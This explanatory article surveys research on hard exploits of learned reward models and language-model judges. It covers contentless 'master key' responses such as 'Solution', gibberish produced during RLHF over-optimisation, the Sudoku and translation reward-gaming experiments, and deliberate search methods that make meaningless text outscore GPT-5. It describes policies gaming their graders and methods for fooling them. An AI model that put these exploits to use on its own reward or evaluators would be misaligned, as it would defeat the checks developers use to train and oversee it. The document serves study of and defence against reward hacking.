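# Hard exploits of learned reward models and language-model judges

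## What is a hard exploit of a learned grader?

A hard exploit of a learned grader is an output that fails its task outright but still gets a high score from the trained model that marks it. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave such a model a maths question, the correct answer, and the single word "Solution" as the response to mark. The model returned YES, marking the response as correct.

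Much of what people want from a language model is hard to check with a fixed rule. No simple program can tell a good summary from a poor one, and paying people to read millions of outputs costs too much. Developers therefore have another model, called a learned grader, score the outputs. They use the scores to rank systems and as the reward in training. A wrong score does more damage in training because it pushes the model toward the wrong behavior.

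### How a grade becomes a training signal

The older kind of learned grader is the reward model, which gives each output a single number for quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how to build one. The team, at OpenAI, showed paid labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. They then added a final layer that outputs one number to a language model and trained it on the labellers' choices, about 65,000 of which they released. Training treats the gap between two summaries' scores as a prediction of the labeller's choice, and adjusts the scores when the prediction is wrong. A gap of zero predicts that the labeller is equally likely to pick either summary, while a gap of two points predicts a roughly 88% chance that the labeller picks the higher-scoring one.

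Only the differences between scores are meaningful here, so a score of +5 means nothing by itself. The model will also score a text unlike any that people compared, even though nothing in the procedure determines what that score should be.

A language-model judge is a general or fine-tuned language model prompted to give a verdict. Zhao and colleagues studied reference-based judging, in which the judge receives the question, the correct answer and a response, and decides whether the response matches the correct answer. Their standard prompt tells the judge to compare only the final answers and to output NO if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. A YES becomes a reward of 1 and a NO a reward of 0. This should be one of the easier grading tasks, since the judge doesn't have to solve the problem. Developers use reference-based judging where an exact-match rule would reject a correct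 answer because of its wording.

Reinforcement learning can use either kind of grader. The model under training, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt, the grader scores them, and an update makes the responses with above-average scores more probable. The update uses only the scores, not any reasons behind them. If a response containing only a colon scores 1 on a question where the policy's real attempts to answer mostly score 0, the update makes that response more probable.

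Most training of this kind also includes a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, based on a measure of how far the policy's probability distribution over texts differs from that of the model from which training started. The penalty lowers the reward as the policy comes to favour texts that the starting model would seldom write. Stiennon and colleagues say it serves to deter the policy from settling on a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and too many special characters among the things that can appear when training goes wrong. Even with the penalty, a policy still gains by moving to a strange output if this raises the grader's score by more than the penalty subtracts.

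### Telling a hard exploit from a soft bias

Graders are much better known for soft biases than for hard exploits. A soft bias raises the score of a real answer for having some feature, and length is the standard example. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common way policies game their rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists other biases, including sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and preferences for answers in a certain position and for redundant whitespace.

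To separate these from hard exploits, it helps to check whether the output does any of the task, whether the score rises gradually or jumps as the feature grows, and whether one pattern works across many prompts.

Suppose a response to "What is 17 times 24?" gives the correct answer, 408, and then adds four paragraphs about why multiplication matters. If the grader scores this higher than a plain "408", it has a length bias. Exploiting that bias counts as soft because the response still contains the right answer and each extra paragraph raises the score only a little, until the effect wears off. Generality alone doesn't distinguish it from a hard exploit, since both work on a great many prompts.

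A second response sets out neat, confident working and arrives at 398. It fails the task, and a judge that passes it has made a serious mistake. But this is an ordinary grading error, because the text that fooled the judge is about 17 and 24 and wouldn't work as a response to a question about train timetables. It would be closer to a hard exploit if a policy learned a style of writing that made the judge accept wrong answers to every sort of question, because the style would then be the pattern that fools the judge.

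A response consisting of a single colon meets all three tests for a hard exploit. It does none of the task. Its score doesn't climb gradually, because it contains no real answer to improve and gets full marks at once. The same colon also works on many questions, and using it doesn't require reading any of them.

Scores can also jump suddenly in longer exploits. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a model to produce meaningless text that a reward model would score highly, then cut the text off at various lengths and scored each version. At 1,792 tokens (words or fragments of words), the average score was about +7, well under the average for good answers. At 2,048 tokens it was above +30. A preference for long answers would probably not cause such a sudden rise.

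The boundary between a soft bias and a hard exploit is a matter of degree. Extra whitespace around a correct answer that raises the score slightly is a soft bias. A single blank space as the entire response, which Zhao and colleagues also tried, is a hard exploit if the judge accepts it, though the feature is much the same. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a less clear case, a summariser trained on a reward for staying faithful to a set of news articles. More than 90% of its summaries shrank to two tokens or fewer. A two-token summary can hardly contradict the articles, so it is faithful in a narrow sense, but it is useless as a summary. Whether it does "any of the task" depends on whether the task is to stay faithful to the articles or to write a useful summary of them.

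The vocabulary is as unsettled as the boundary. Pang and colleagues write "reward gaming" and avoid "reward hacking" because "reward hacking" also covers a system that rewrites the code that computes its reward. Zhao and colleagues do use "reward hacking", and call their contentless responses "master keys". Lambert uses "over-optimization" for everything from mild wordiness to nonsense. Zhang and colleagues write about adversarial examples and sort them by whether a person can read them, which groups the word "Solution" with long or flattering answers and separates it from gibberish. That is a reasonable way to sort attacks, but it misses the distinction that matters here, because "Solution" is readable yet answers nothing.

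### Why a good test score does not rule them out

Developers usually check a grader on held-out data, meaning comparisons or marked answers that they kept out of its training. A grader that agrees with the human labels on, say, 95% of this data looks safe to use, but that figure is an average over ordinary outputs, and training pushes the policy towards whichever outputs score highest.

A hypothetical grader might mark 999 of every 1,000 outputs correctly but give top marks to the other one, which is worthless. Its accuracy is 99.9%. A policy that samples many thousands of outputs will eventually produce the worthless one, and if that output outscores the honest attempts, each update makes it more common. By the end of training, the policy may produce little else, and the grader, though unchanged, would then be wrong nearly every time.

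Pang and colleagues built a case of this kind with Sudoku grids. They trained a small classifier to tell valid grids from invalid ones, using half a million examples labelled valid and half a million labelled invalid. They planted 500 invalid grids among the examples labelled valid, and only those 500 ended in the digit 7. The classifier scored 99.3% on held-out data, but it also accepted as valid all 1,000 randomly sampled invalid grids that ended in 7. When they used it as the reward for a model that completes partly filled grids, the average reward rose above 0.8 out of 1 and about 85% of the outputs ended in 7, but the share of valid grids never reached 15%. A similar model trained to imitate the examples, including the planted errors, got 74.7% right.

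The same result can occur without bad labels. In another version, all the training grids ended in 1, so the classifier had no examples of other endings. It passed one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1 and 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit. Held-out accuracy was 96.5%, but it didn't measure this failure because the held-out grids also all ended in 1.

These are constructed cases with tiny models, and in the Sudoku runs Pang and colleagues generally set the strength of the KL penalty to whatever gave the highest reward on validation data, which favours exploitation. They claim only that such failures can happen, not how often they do. But graders in real use can also score well on tests and still be easy to fool. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model that Zhao and colleagues used as a judge, gets 94.3% on VerifyBench, a public test of reference-based judging, and agrees closely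 with human markers (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yet it accepted a bare colon as the correct answer to about 90% of the grade-school maths questions in one set. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models.

Accuracy also ignores the size of an error. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks outputs, not on how far apart their scores are. A worthless text that scores slightly above a good answer counts as one error, and so does one that scores 25 points above it. The second gives a policy in training a much stronger incentive to produce the worthless text.

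### Existence, search and ordinary training

A flaw in a grader does not necessarily spoil a training run. The evidence supports different answers to three questions that are easy to confuse: whether an exploit exists, whether a deliberate search can find it, and whether ordinary training reaches it.

The gibberish result settles the first two for the reward models that Zhang and colleagues attacked, and shows why they differ. Random strings of tokens scored badly, and against the top-ranked model none of them beat a good answer, so anyone who tested that model only on random strings would have thought it sound. Only optimising against the score found the strings that worked. The result is much weaker evidence about ordinary training because, unlike in a normal run, Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty and passed the attacking model's text through a fixed scrambling of its vocabulary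 before the reward model scored it. The scrambling took the search far outside normal language.

There is a theoretical reason to expect that many exploits stay out of reach during training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) criticize ranking accuracy for treating all of a grader's errors as equally harmful. They prove that wrong rewards on outputs the starting policy almost never produces have a negligible effect on training, because each output affects the update in proportion to its probability. A gibberish string with a very high score is then harmless if the policy has practically no chance of writing it. The proof covers a simplified setting with one prompt and exact updates instead of estimates from samples. It also holds only for a limited length of training, and longer runs require the bad outputs to be exponentially rarer at the start.

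So "rare" has to mean very rare. In the Sudoku experiment with the planted errors, the policy learned to produce solutions ending in 7, even though only about 0.1% of the reference solutions did. That rate may seem safe to someone reading a few dozen samples, but such solutions will come up repeatedly in a training run that draws many thousands.

By the same reasoning, the exploits to worry about in practice would be those close to what a policy already writes. "Thought process:" is a natural way to begin a genuine solution, and a policy only has to stop there to produce the exploit. Zhao and colleagues found this weakness by accident, when one of their training runs degenerated into phrases like this, which their judge kept rewarding.

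## What did early training against learned rewards produce?

Between 2019 and 2022, three teams trained language models against learned rewards and published outputs from training runs that went wrong. The outputs range from gibberish to poor but recognisable summaries, so only some count as hard exploits. A fourth team fitted curves to the decline in quality and found that it was smooth.

### 2019: the same gibberish for every prompt

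Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue book excerpts in a positive tone. Before using human labellers, they used a small classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. GPT-2 read an excerpt and added 24 tokens, and the reward was the classifier's log odds that the text was positive. Log odds of 0 mean an even chance, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

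The continuations stayed readable with a KL penalty, but without one the policy wrote the same line whatever text it was continuing: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Ziegler and colleagues print two continuations for each of three excerpts, and all six are this line, even though one excerpt is a conversation about whether a man was on a plane that exploded. The average score was about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is positive.

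They also tried replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, but the policy still wrote gibberish. The gibberish now differed a little from one continuation to the next, but every printed example contained "Love this ride instantly", and the average score was again about +8.

The repeated line is a hard exploit, since it doesn't continue the story and scores almost perfectly on every prompt shown. But the classifier was easy to exploit because it had learned only to judge the sentiment of product reviews, and nothing in that training required it to penalize incoherent text. Ziegler and colleagues expected incoherence and relied on the KL penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. Their result therefore doesn't establish that a reward model trained on human comparisons would also reward gibberish, though a deliberate search in 2026 did establish this for some reward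 models.

When they did train on human labels, the problem was different. They used 60,000 labels to train models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and got what they call "smart copiers". The models copied 71% of their summary sentences whole from the source for Reddit and 98% for news. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, but preferred the first three sentences of the source to the models' summaries.

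Copied summaries have the advantage of usually being accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries, and found 26 and 29 of them accurate, respectively. They had instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspect that some labellers checked mainly for copying because it was quick. If so, the reward model had learned the labellers' preferences correctly, and the labels were at fault. The copied summaries are also real summaries, though low-effort ones, so this is a soft bias.

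In the same project, a policy collapsed because of a coding error, not a flaw in the grader. The error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pursued the lowest scores while the policy stayed close to natural language. Labellers were instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. A policy that writes one kind of text for every prompt is thus a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the grader is flawed.

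### 2020: summaries built on one template

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model for Reddit summaries, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

After a little optimisation against the reward model, labellers preferred the summaries more often than before. As optimisation continued, their preference fell further and further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference, meaning that labellers tended to like higher-scoring summaries less. Optimising for ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference, had a similar effect, so the problem isn't limited to learned graders.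 Quality under ROUGE peaked earlier and at a lower level.

An appendix contains eight summaries from a heavily over-optimised policy. For a post about a landlord who hasn't repaired a fridge, the summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The other posts cover topics including gymnastics, old scars, a roommate's rent and a girlfriend's ex, yet all eight summaries contain the triple question mark followed immediately by "negatively effecting". They all also misspell "thought" as "thoght" and use "dumbass" and "pls", the latter often in the form "pls halp".

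Whether this is a hard exploit is debatable. The fixed phrases contain no information about the post and recur whatever its subject, much like the gibberish of 2019. But Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries "do still reflect the rough gist of the post", and a reader can tell that the landlord is putting off the repair. The policy had found a template, but it still had to use the post's content to fill the gaps. Human preference also declined gradually as optimisation continued. The case therefore looks more like a set of soft biases pushed to an extreme. The samples don't show how much reward each phrase earned, though, so one phrase might have exploited a sharp flaw while the others were harmless habits.

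### 2022: three ways for a flaw to get in

The cases from 2019 and 2020 show what can happen when a grader is flawed, but not how the flaw gets there. Pang and colleagues identified three causes: labelling errors, natural spurious correlations and inputs that the reward data don't cover. They ran experiments on each.

Their example of labelling errors is the Sudoku grids ending in 7. The mislabelled grids made up only 0.05% of the reward data, yet the policy came to end most of its grids in 7. The reward was the classifier's estimate of the probability that a grid is valid. The average reward was above 0.8, which should have meant that more than 80% of the grids were valid, but fewer than 15% were.

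The flaw was narrow. The classifier had accepted every complete but invalid grid ending in 7 in their sample, but when Pang and colleagues gave it 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7 and had missing cells, it accepted none. The reward data explain the difference. They included 100,000 grids with cells removed, all labelled invalid, but no complete grid ending in 7 that was labelled invalid. A classifier that treated every complete grid ending in 7 as valid would therefore have made no mistakes on its training labels, while one that judged these grids correctly would have made 500 more errors as measured against those labels. If the 500 mislabelled grids had had nothing in common, the classifier would have had no simple rule to learn from them. The equivalent with human labellers would be a systematic error, such as misjudging every text on some rare topic.

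Spurious correlations can arise even when every label is correct. In another Sudoku experiment, Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 randomly sampled invalid ones. The bottom row repeated a digit in 99.9% of the invalid grids, about as often as expected by chance, since nine random digits avoid a repeat only about once in 1,000 tries. A classifier could therefore do very well by looking at the bottom row alone, and this one reached 99.9% accuracy on test data. But a policy can easily write a bottom row without repeats and get the rest of the grid wrong. In the first 1,500 steps of training, 92.8% of the outputs with no repeat in the bottom row were invalid, and these invalid grids received an average reward of 0.98.

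The same thing happened with real translation data. Pang and colleagues used a set of English translations from Chinese in which experts had marked the most serious errors, up to five per translation. They trained a scorer to predict whether each word lay outside the marked errors, and used its predictions to reward a translation model word by word. The experts had left 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") unmarked, so an ellipsis earned a reward near one wherever the translation model put it. During training, the share of sampled translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. The total reward also rose, but the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 23.1 before this training and never more than 21.0 in any run.

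In other runs, the policy favoured different words. One was "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the words in the reward data and which the experts had left unmarked about 95% of the time. The policy wrote that "66 countries and regions have been able to conduct the evidence", where the reference says they had reported evidence of Zika transmission. In another run, it favoured "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning particular words wouldn't help much, because the policy could switch to others that are harder to notice. Adding an unnecessary ellipsis to a real translation is still a soft bias, but adding "conduct" had begun to destroy the meaning of the surrounding sentences.

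Uncovered inputs result from gaps in the reward model's training data. The simplest case is Pang and colleagues' classifier, which was trained only on grids ending in 1. A policy trained on its scores reached an average reward above 0.8, though fewer than 10% of its grids were valid. The near-empty news summaries have the same cause. The shortest summary in the reward data was seven tokens long, so the data did not determine what score a two-token summary should get, and the faithfulness classifier happened to score such summaries highly.

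Their last example uses BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality that its developers trained on expert ratings. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations had more than 40% of their three-word sequences repeated, and only about 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens. Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English model with BLEURT as the reward and looked at its translations of long passages. Early in training, the very repetitive translations averaged 42.7 on BLEURT and those with little repetition averaged 42.3, so the policy lost no reward by repeating itself. As training continued, BLEURT scores and repetition both increased, and one translation printed in the paper ends by repeating "and then, you know" over and over. The average BLEURT score on the whole test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, which would normally count as a success.

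They also tried stronger KL penalties in this experiment, but the repetition persisted even with a large one. This is probably because, as Pang and colleagues note, models trained to imitate human text often already give high probability to repetitive or unreasonably short outputs. When they do, the penalty for producing those outputs is small. Pang and colleagues expect a larger penalty to improve true quality in some settings, but found its strength hard to tune.

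In all three situations, the reward data lacked the examples that would have corrected the mistake. There were no complete grids ending in 7 labeled "invalid", hardly any invalid grids with a clean bottom row, and almost no long, repetitive translations with low ratings. The test data had the same gaps, so accuracy stayed high. The flaw is sharper when the missing examples share a simple feature that the policy can add to any output, such as a final digit, because one small change can then turn a low score into a high one.

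The earlier cases fit this account fairly well, though nobody tested it on them. The Amazon reviews presumably contained nothing like "These These These", so the 2019 gibberish was an uncovered input. "Love this ride" sounds like part of a happy customer's review, so a natural correlation may also have contributed. Stiennon and colleagues say that their reward model saw only a small amount of data from a narrow range of summaries, which also suggests uncovered inputs. The copied summaries are closest to labelling error, because the problem began with what labellers chose to reward.

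The clearest similarity among the cases is that a pattern recurs across prompts while the score keeps rising. Because the score didn't reveal the problem, the researchers had to read samples or apply a second measure, such as a check of the Sudoku rules. In several cases they had also loosened the KL penalty that usually restrains the policy. Ziegler and colleagues removed it, Stiennon and colleagues weakened it on purpose, and Pang and colleagues tuned it for the highest reward in their Sudoku runs. The translation runs that produced ellipses are an exception. Their penalty coefficient was 0.1, compared with 0.001 in a well-known project of the time that Pang and colleagues mention, although coefficients are only roughly comparable between rewards on different scales.

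### Smooth curves from the same kind of training

The best-known measurements of this period seem to describe something much milder. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how true quality changes as a policy optimises an imperfect reward model. Measuring this with people would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of its verdicts to train smaller "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

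They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a fixed policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the average gold score R followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

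Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy has a score of zero. The coefficient α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The reinforcement learning score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then declines more gently, because log d grows more slowly than d. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning formula for the score probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

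They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000. β shrinks steadily as the proxy gets larger, so larger reward models tolerate more optimisation. They attribute the β term mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. This is Pang and colleagues' problem of uncovered inputs, measured as an average.

In their set-up, adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score a policy had at a given divergence. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the training early would. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

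*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality. Since these methods have no separate grader to fool, a smooth decline of this kind doesn't show that a policy has found a particular flaw in a grader. The curves are also limited in what they predict. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data but didn't arrive at an explicit law for its effect.

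A smooth average is compatible with sharp failures underneath. If the average falls by half a point, every answer may have become half a point worse, or one answer in ten may have become five points worse while the others stayed as they were. And if a policy falls into an exploit on different prompts at different times, the average will decline gradually even though each prompt fails all at once. Gao and colleagues print one example of how irregular a single question can be, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a very small proxy choosing the answers:

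| Number of answers sampled | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score rises, drops below zero and then recovers, which looks nothing like the average curve. In the last row, the right answer is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole higher. The gold model is itself a learned grader, so if it shares a flaw with the proxy, an answer that exploits the flaw will look like a real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want, and that reward models may have a good deal in common.

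This does not mean that their curves hide a collapse. Every answer in the riddle example is a readable sentence or phrase, and best-of-n can only pick from what the starting policy already writes. Even the best of 60,000 answers corresponds to a divergence of only about 10 from the starting policy, whereas Stiennon and colleagues took their template summaries from a policy at 250. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each update starts from a policy that has already changed. The policy's capability also matters. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

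## Can gibberish outscore a good answer?

In most of the training runs from 2019 to 2022, exploits appeared as a by-product. Later researchers searched for them deliberately, trying only to raise a grader's score. Zhang and colleagues produced meaningless text that outscored answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 in all 800 attempts against a leading reward model.

How much such a result proves depends on what information the attack had and what it could change. Zhang and colleagues' attack had no access to the reward model's weights or internal workings, and received only one number for each text it submitted. But it could submit any text, and it did so 512 times for each training update.

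### How the search leaves natural language

The attack uses a language model that writes replies and a fixed table that swaps every token for another one. The attacking model reads a prompt from a collection of real user conversations and writes eight replies. The table then replaces their tokens, and the reward model scores each result as an answer to the original prompt. Training favours the replies whose swapped versions scored above average.

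Suppose the table turns "the" into "Enumeration" and "dog" into "Concat". A reply that repeats "the dog" reaches the reward model as text that repeats "Enumeration Concat". If that text scores higher than the other seven, the attacking model learns to write "the dog" more often. At the start of training, the attacking model still writes ordinary English, and only the reward model receives nonsense.

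Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of the swap. In the first, which they call identity token mapping, they passed token numbers unchanged from the attacking model (Qwen3-8B) to the reward model (built on Llama 3.1). The two models number their tokens differently, so token 5,000 in Qwen's vocabulary became whatever token has that number in Llama's. In the second, called random permutation, both models use the Llama numbering, and the researchers shuffled the vocabulary once at random, leaving a set of special tokens in place.

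The swap matters because training can only reward what the policy samples. After "My dog likes to", a language model assigns nearly all the probability to sensible continuations. If it gives each of ten nonsense tokens a one-in-a-million chance, the full sequence has a chance of one in 10^60, and no training run will ever sample it. With the table in place, gibberish is as probable as the fluent reply it replaces, so the first training batch already consists of gibberish. Small changes in what the attacking model writes then make small changes in the gibberish, which lets the search improve it gradually.

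The attacking model probably doesn't stay fluent. The shuffled table swaps tokens one for one, so the heavy repetition in the finished gibberish must also be in the text before the swap. By then the table had served its main purpose, which was to start the search from outputs that an ordinary policy would never produce.

### Scores against two reward models

Zhang and colleagues mainly attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, but also attacked a sister model built on Qwen3-8B. They tested each attack on 100 new prompts asking for facts, opinions, random choices and creative writing, with eight replies to each prompt. A reply counted as a success if it scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

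| Text scored | Mean score, Llama reward model | Share above GPT-5's answer | Mean score, Qwen reward model | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish from identity token mapping | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish from random permutation | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

If we read the scores literally as predictions of human preference, a gap of 26 points means odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish to GPT-5's answer. No finite set of human comparisons could justify such confidence about any pair of texts.

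The scores were also consistent across replies to the same prompt. For random permutation against the Llama reward model, the lowest of the eight scores for a prompt averaged +42.78 and the highest +44.54. Against the Qwen reward model, 743 of the 800 replies succeeded. All eight replies failed on six of the 100 prompts, which accounts for 48 of the 57 failures. So whether the attack worked seems to have depended on the prompt and hardly at all on luck in sampling. GPT-5's answers to those six prompts may have scored unusually well.

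One test prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack's reply contained no story. It repeated "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages and scored +43.75, while GPT-5's story scored +30.63. Another prompt asked for the worst thing about being a graduate student. The attack's reply mixed English fragments with repeated Czech and Vietnamese words and scored +36.50, while GPT-5's reply scored +28.75.

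The graduate-student reply also repeats one string many times, a meaningless marker that the Llama tokenizer holds in reserve. This is probably a side effect of the method, because Qwen's vocabulary is larger than Llama's and Zhang and colleagues changed every token number too high for Llama to the highest valid one. Some of the success of identity token mapping may therefore depend on a string that a developer could delete from incoming text. The same explanation doesn't work for the reply about the girl and her dog, which came from random permutation. Zhang and colleagues describe that reply as repeated code terms, foreign fragments and punctuation.

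### What the controls rule out

Random sequences of 2,048 tokens scored poorly, which is evidence against another explanation for the table, that the reward models give high scores to anything strange. On the Llama reward model, the best of the eight random sequences for each prompt averaged only −2.33. On the Qwen reward model, eight of the 800 sequences beat GPT-5's answer, but the best of eight averaged −6.87, so these successes more likely came from prompts where GPT-5's answer scored very low than from random sequences that scored high.

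Both reward models thus penalise arbitrary nonsense, but the control puts only an upper limit on how common effective nonsense is. If none of 800 random strings succeeds, the true rate is probably below about 0.4%, but it could be one in a thousand or one in a number with hundreds of digits.

The swap alone did not produce the high scores, as it might have if scrambled English kept some statistical trace of real writing that the reward model scores highly. Before any training, the replies from random permutation had a mean score of −18.15 under the Llama reward model, well below random tokens, and only nine of the 800 (1.125%) beat GPT-5. The table and the reward model didn't change during training, so the 62-point climb came entirely from training on the scores.

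When the finished texts were cut short at different lengths, the score jumped only with the last 256 of 2,048 tokens. Very short openings scored below zero, and longer ones moved up and down at modest positive values without ever reaching GPT-5's average. The first seven-eighths of the text therefore scores low without the ending and isn't a weaker version of the same exploit.

It's not clear what the last 256 tokens contribute. They could contain a pattern that would score well anywhere, or they could work only after a long run of the right nonsense. Cutting text from the end can't show which is true, and Zhang and colleagues report the test only for identity token mapping on the Llama reward model. Training may also have contributed to the result, because the attacking model was scored only on finished replies, which could run to 2,048 tokens, and got no reward for reaching a high score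 by the halfway point.

On this evidence, high-scoring gibberish is uncommon. It has to be a particular kind of nonsense, and in at least one case there also has to be enough of it.

Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty, which suited their aim of finding what the reward model would reward if nothing else constrained the search. Restoring the penalty wouldn't have recreated normal training, because it would have compared the attacking model with its starting model on the text before the swap. A fluent reply would have incurred no penalty, even though the reward model received gibberish. Ordinary training has no table, so the penalty applies to the gibberish itself.

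### Failures a fluent attacker can find

A search that stays within a language model's normal output is more informative about the failures a real policy might meet. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) built such a search to collect failures and retrain reward models on them. Their attacker starts as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the reward model scores its replies unaltered.

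This creates a difficulty that Zhang and colleagues didn't have. Gibberish is obviously a bad answer, but a fluent reply with a high score may simply be good. Bukharin and colleagues therefore brought in a second reward model. The attacker could see the scores from both models and nothing of how either worked. Writing R₁ for the score from the target, R₂ for the score from the second model and T for the target's average score on ordinary replies to the same prompt, they rewarded the attacker with

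R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above T.

A reply that scored above T always got a higher reward than one that didn't. They normalised the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12. With λ at 10, a reply that both models score at +1 gets a reward of 1 − 10 = −9. If the target scores a reply at +1 and the second model scores it at −2, the reward is 1 + 20 = 21. The attacker therefore gains most by finding replies that the second model rates as terrible but the target still rates above average.

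Both parts of the formula were necessary. In a test with a gold reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' work, the full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts. It succeeded on 16% when the two models had equal weights, and on none without the requirement to beat T.

Small disagreements between two reward models are mostly noise, and only extreme ones are useful for finding failures. Bukharin and colleagues found practically no correlation between the size of the disagreement and the gold score on ordinary replies (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on the attacker's replies. They therefore kept only the replies on which the two models disagreed far more than usual.

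Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that were then among the best on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's reply above another reply but an independent judge preferred the other one. The judges were two large language models and four people who didn't know which method had produced which reply. The last column of the table gives the human verdict on ordinary training that the researchers deliberately ran for three times as long as it took to get the best results.

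| Reward model attacked | What the attack found | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge | Overlong ordinary training, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Replies that repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Replies without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

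The human figures rest on about 50 samples for each method, so differences of a few points mean nothing, but the difference between 83% and 24% for the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model is too large to dismiss for that reason. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial replies may deceive language-model judges too. That seems to have happened here, although part of the gap may come from their rule that a language-model judge had to give the same verdict with the replies in either order. A developer who relied on Llama 405B to check that reward model would have missed most of the failures that people noticed.

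Only some of the examples in the table are hard exploits. Repeating the prompt back to the user is one, since it does none of the task and should work on any prompt. A reply without punctuation may still answer the question, so a high score for it is closer to an odd soft bias. A long answer with nonsense in the middle falls between the two. It also shows that "within natural language" is a loose description, because a model that starts out fluent can still learn to insert random text.

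Ordinary training produced far fewer exploits than the deliberate attack, even when it ran for far too long. In the test with the gold model, Bukharin and colleagues found that much of what the over-trained policies wrote was good work with small quirks such as excessive formatting. They also applied a stricter standard there, which counted a reply only if the target model scored it above average and the gold model scored it about two standard deviations below average. Overlong training met this standard on 1.3% of the test prompts, compared with all of them for the deliberate attack.

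Most of the failures were specific to one reward model. Replies that worked on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other, and Bukharin and colleagues found only weak transfer involving the Skywork model. As they acknowledge, though, their method reveals little about flaws that reward models share, because the attacker gets no reward when both models overrate the same bad reply and so don't disagree.

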